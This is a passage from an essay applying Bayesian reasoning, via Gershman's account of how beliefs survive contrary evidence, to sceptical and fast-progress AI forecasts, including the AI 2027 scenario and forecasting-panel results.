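Most sceptics blame the benchmarks for every failure rather than a new assumption each time, and this changes the arithmetic. Suppose that r is 1 and that A is a single assumption, either true of all the benchmarks or false of all of them. The first failure lowers the probability of T from 0.9 to 0.78 and that of A from 0.6 to 0.13. Later failures change neither probability, because the first has already ruled out the combination of T and A, and the remaining combinations all predict further failures. After five failures the probability of T is still 0.78, whereas with a new auxiliary assumption for each failure it would be 0.08.

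Someone who has given up A can legitimately stop explaining each new score, just as someone who has decided that a thermometer is broken does not need to explain each new reading. But without A, past low scores are no longer evidence for T, and there is no longer any reason to predict low scores in future. Anyone who still predicts them is relying on A.

Forecasters have continued to predict slow progress. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel estimated the length of software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The median estimate was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model.

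Blaming A also makes T vulnerable to evidence about A. Suppose that the sceptic has responded to four benchmark records in a row mainly by doubting A, and now gives T a probability of 0.78 and A 0.13. The sceptic then learns that mathematicians are using AI in their research, which is four times as probable if benchmarks track general ability as if they do not. The probability of A should rise to 0.38 and that of T should fall to 0.56.

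Changing T has a different effect. The failures count in full against the original claim but do little damage to the altered one, as with METR's trial. The "advanced AI" of the 2022 tournament had to converse, answer questions, write short programs and play a video game. The AGI of the 2026 survey has to beat most professionals at nearly all their non-manual work. The institute publishes both definitions, so it misleads nobody, but a sceptic who says "decades away" in both years may be making two different claims. The date can also move, since "twenty years away" meant 2042 in 2022 and means 2046 in 2026. A person can therefore repeat the phrase indefinitely without reaching a date that would test it.

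### A fast forecast that ran late

People who expect fast progress respond to failed predictions in the same way. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over programming and then reaching superintelligence, far beyond human ability, during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. At that rate, the advance to superintelligence would take place between late 2027 and mid-2029. Leaving aside any help that AI itself gave to research, they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay it further. In July 2026 they revised the pace to about 75 per cent, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that their timelines had become slightly shorter again.

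The forecasters blamed the schedule and kept their central idea, that AI which automates AI research will soon surpass people at everything. This is reasonable because none of their predictions for 2025 tested that idea, but it also means the idea would have gained no support if those predictions had come true on time. The scenario's dates did lose credibility, although less than slower forecasts did. The scenario predicted that its largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

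Bolder predictions have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts four misses among its first five settled forecasts, including one that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025. The site collects the most prominent public predictions, so its score is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

### Which priors let a belief survive

In *How to never be wrong*, the psychologist Gershman asks what a person must believe for a cherished idea to survive contrary evidence without violating Bayes's rule. The person must give the theory T a high prior compared with the auxiliary assumptions A, and the excuses must have two properties that Gershman calls determinism and sparsity.

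An excuse is deterministic if it makes the failure almost certain. If T again starts at 0.9 and A at 0.6, and the result was certain under T's rivals, the effect on T depends on how likely the result is when A is false. T falls to 0.78 if the result is certain in that case, and to 0.64 if it has only an even chance. "Benchmarks can be misleading" is not a deterministic excuse, since misleading benchmarks might just as well have made AI look worse than it was. "Companies train their models to do well on benchmarks" is a better excuse, because such training would make high scores likely.

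Excuses are sparse if the person thinks that only a few ever apply, even without knowing which ones. Gershman's argument that sparsity makes the failure nearly certain once A is false holds only after the person has learned from a first failure. If A has ten equally probable alternatives and only one predicts the result, the right excuse initially has a 1 in 10 chance of applying when A is false, and the first failure lowers the probability of T from 0.9 to 0.26. Sparsity matters after that, because someone who expects the same excuse to keep applying will find a second failure unsurprising, while someone who thinks any of the ten could apply afresh must accept another 1 in 10 coincidence.

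Several experiments suggest that people think in these ways. Four-year-olds who saw a cause work only some of the time inferred that something hidden was blocking it, rather than putting the failures down to chance. In another study, people suggested rules for picking out numbers up to 1,000, and 83 per cent of their rules were narrow ones, such as the primes, that covered a fifth of the numbers or fewer.

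Dorfman, Gershman and two colleagues tested the division of blame more directly. Participants looked for gold in two mines with different, unknown chances of success. In one condition, they knew that a bandit sometimes replaced the contents of a mine with rocks, so rocks might be the bandit's fault. In the other, a tycoon sometimes replaced the contents with gold. A person who follows Bayes's rule should learn more from gold when there is a bandit and more from rocks when there is a tycoon. Participants' learning shifted in both directions, although they favoured good news overall.

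This evidence supports parts of the model, but Gershman acknowledges that nobody has yet measured people's priors, likelihoods and possible excuses together and checked whether their beliefs about a theory change as the model predicts. Wishful thinking could produce much of the same behaviour, and in simpler experiments people's conclusions depend on both priors and likelihoods but don't follow Bayes's rule exactly. Gershman reviews no such study of AI forecasters, so their persistence could be sound reasoning, stubbornness or both.

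Forecasters who reason with perfect consistency can still be wrong. Le Verrier used the same reasoning for Vulcan as for Neptune, and he died convinced that Vulcan existed, though it does not. Conspiracy theories fit Gershman's conditions especially well, because their supporters have a ready explanation for every contrary fact, often that the source is part of the plot. Gershman concludes that attacking such a belief directly seldom works, and that it is more effective to weaken the auxiliary assumptions protecting it one at a time. For someone who distrusts benchmarks, that means showing what AI does in ordinary professional work, because they would discount another record score.
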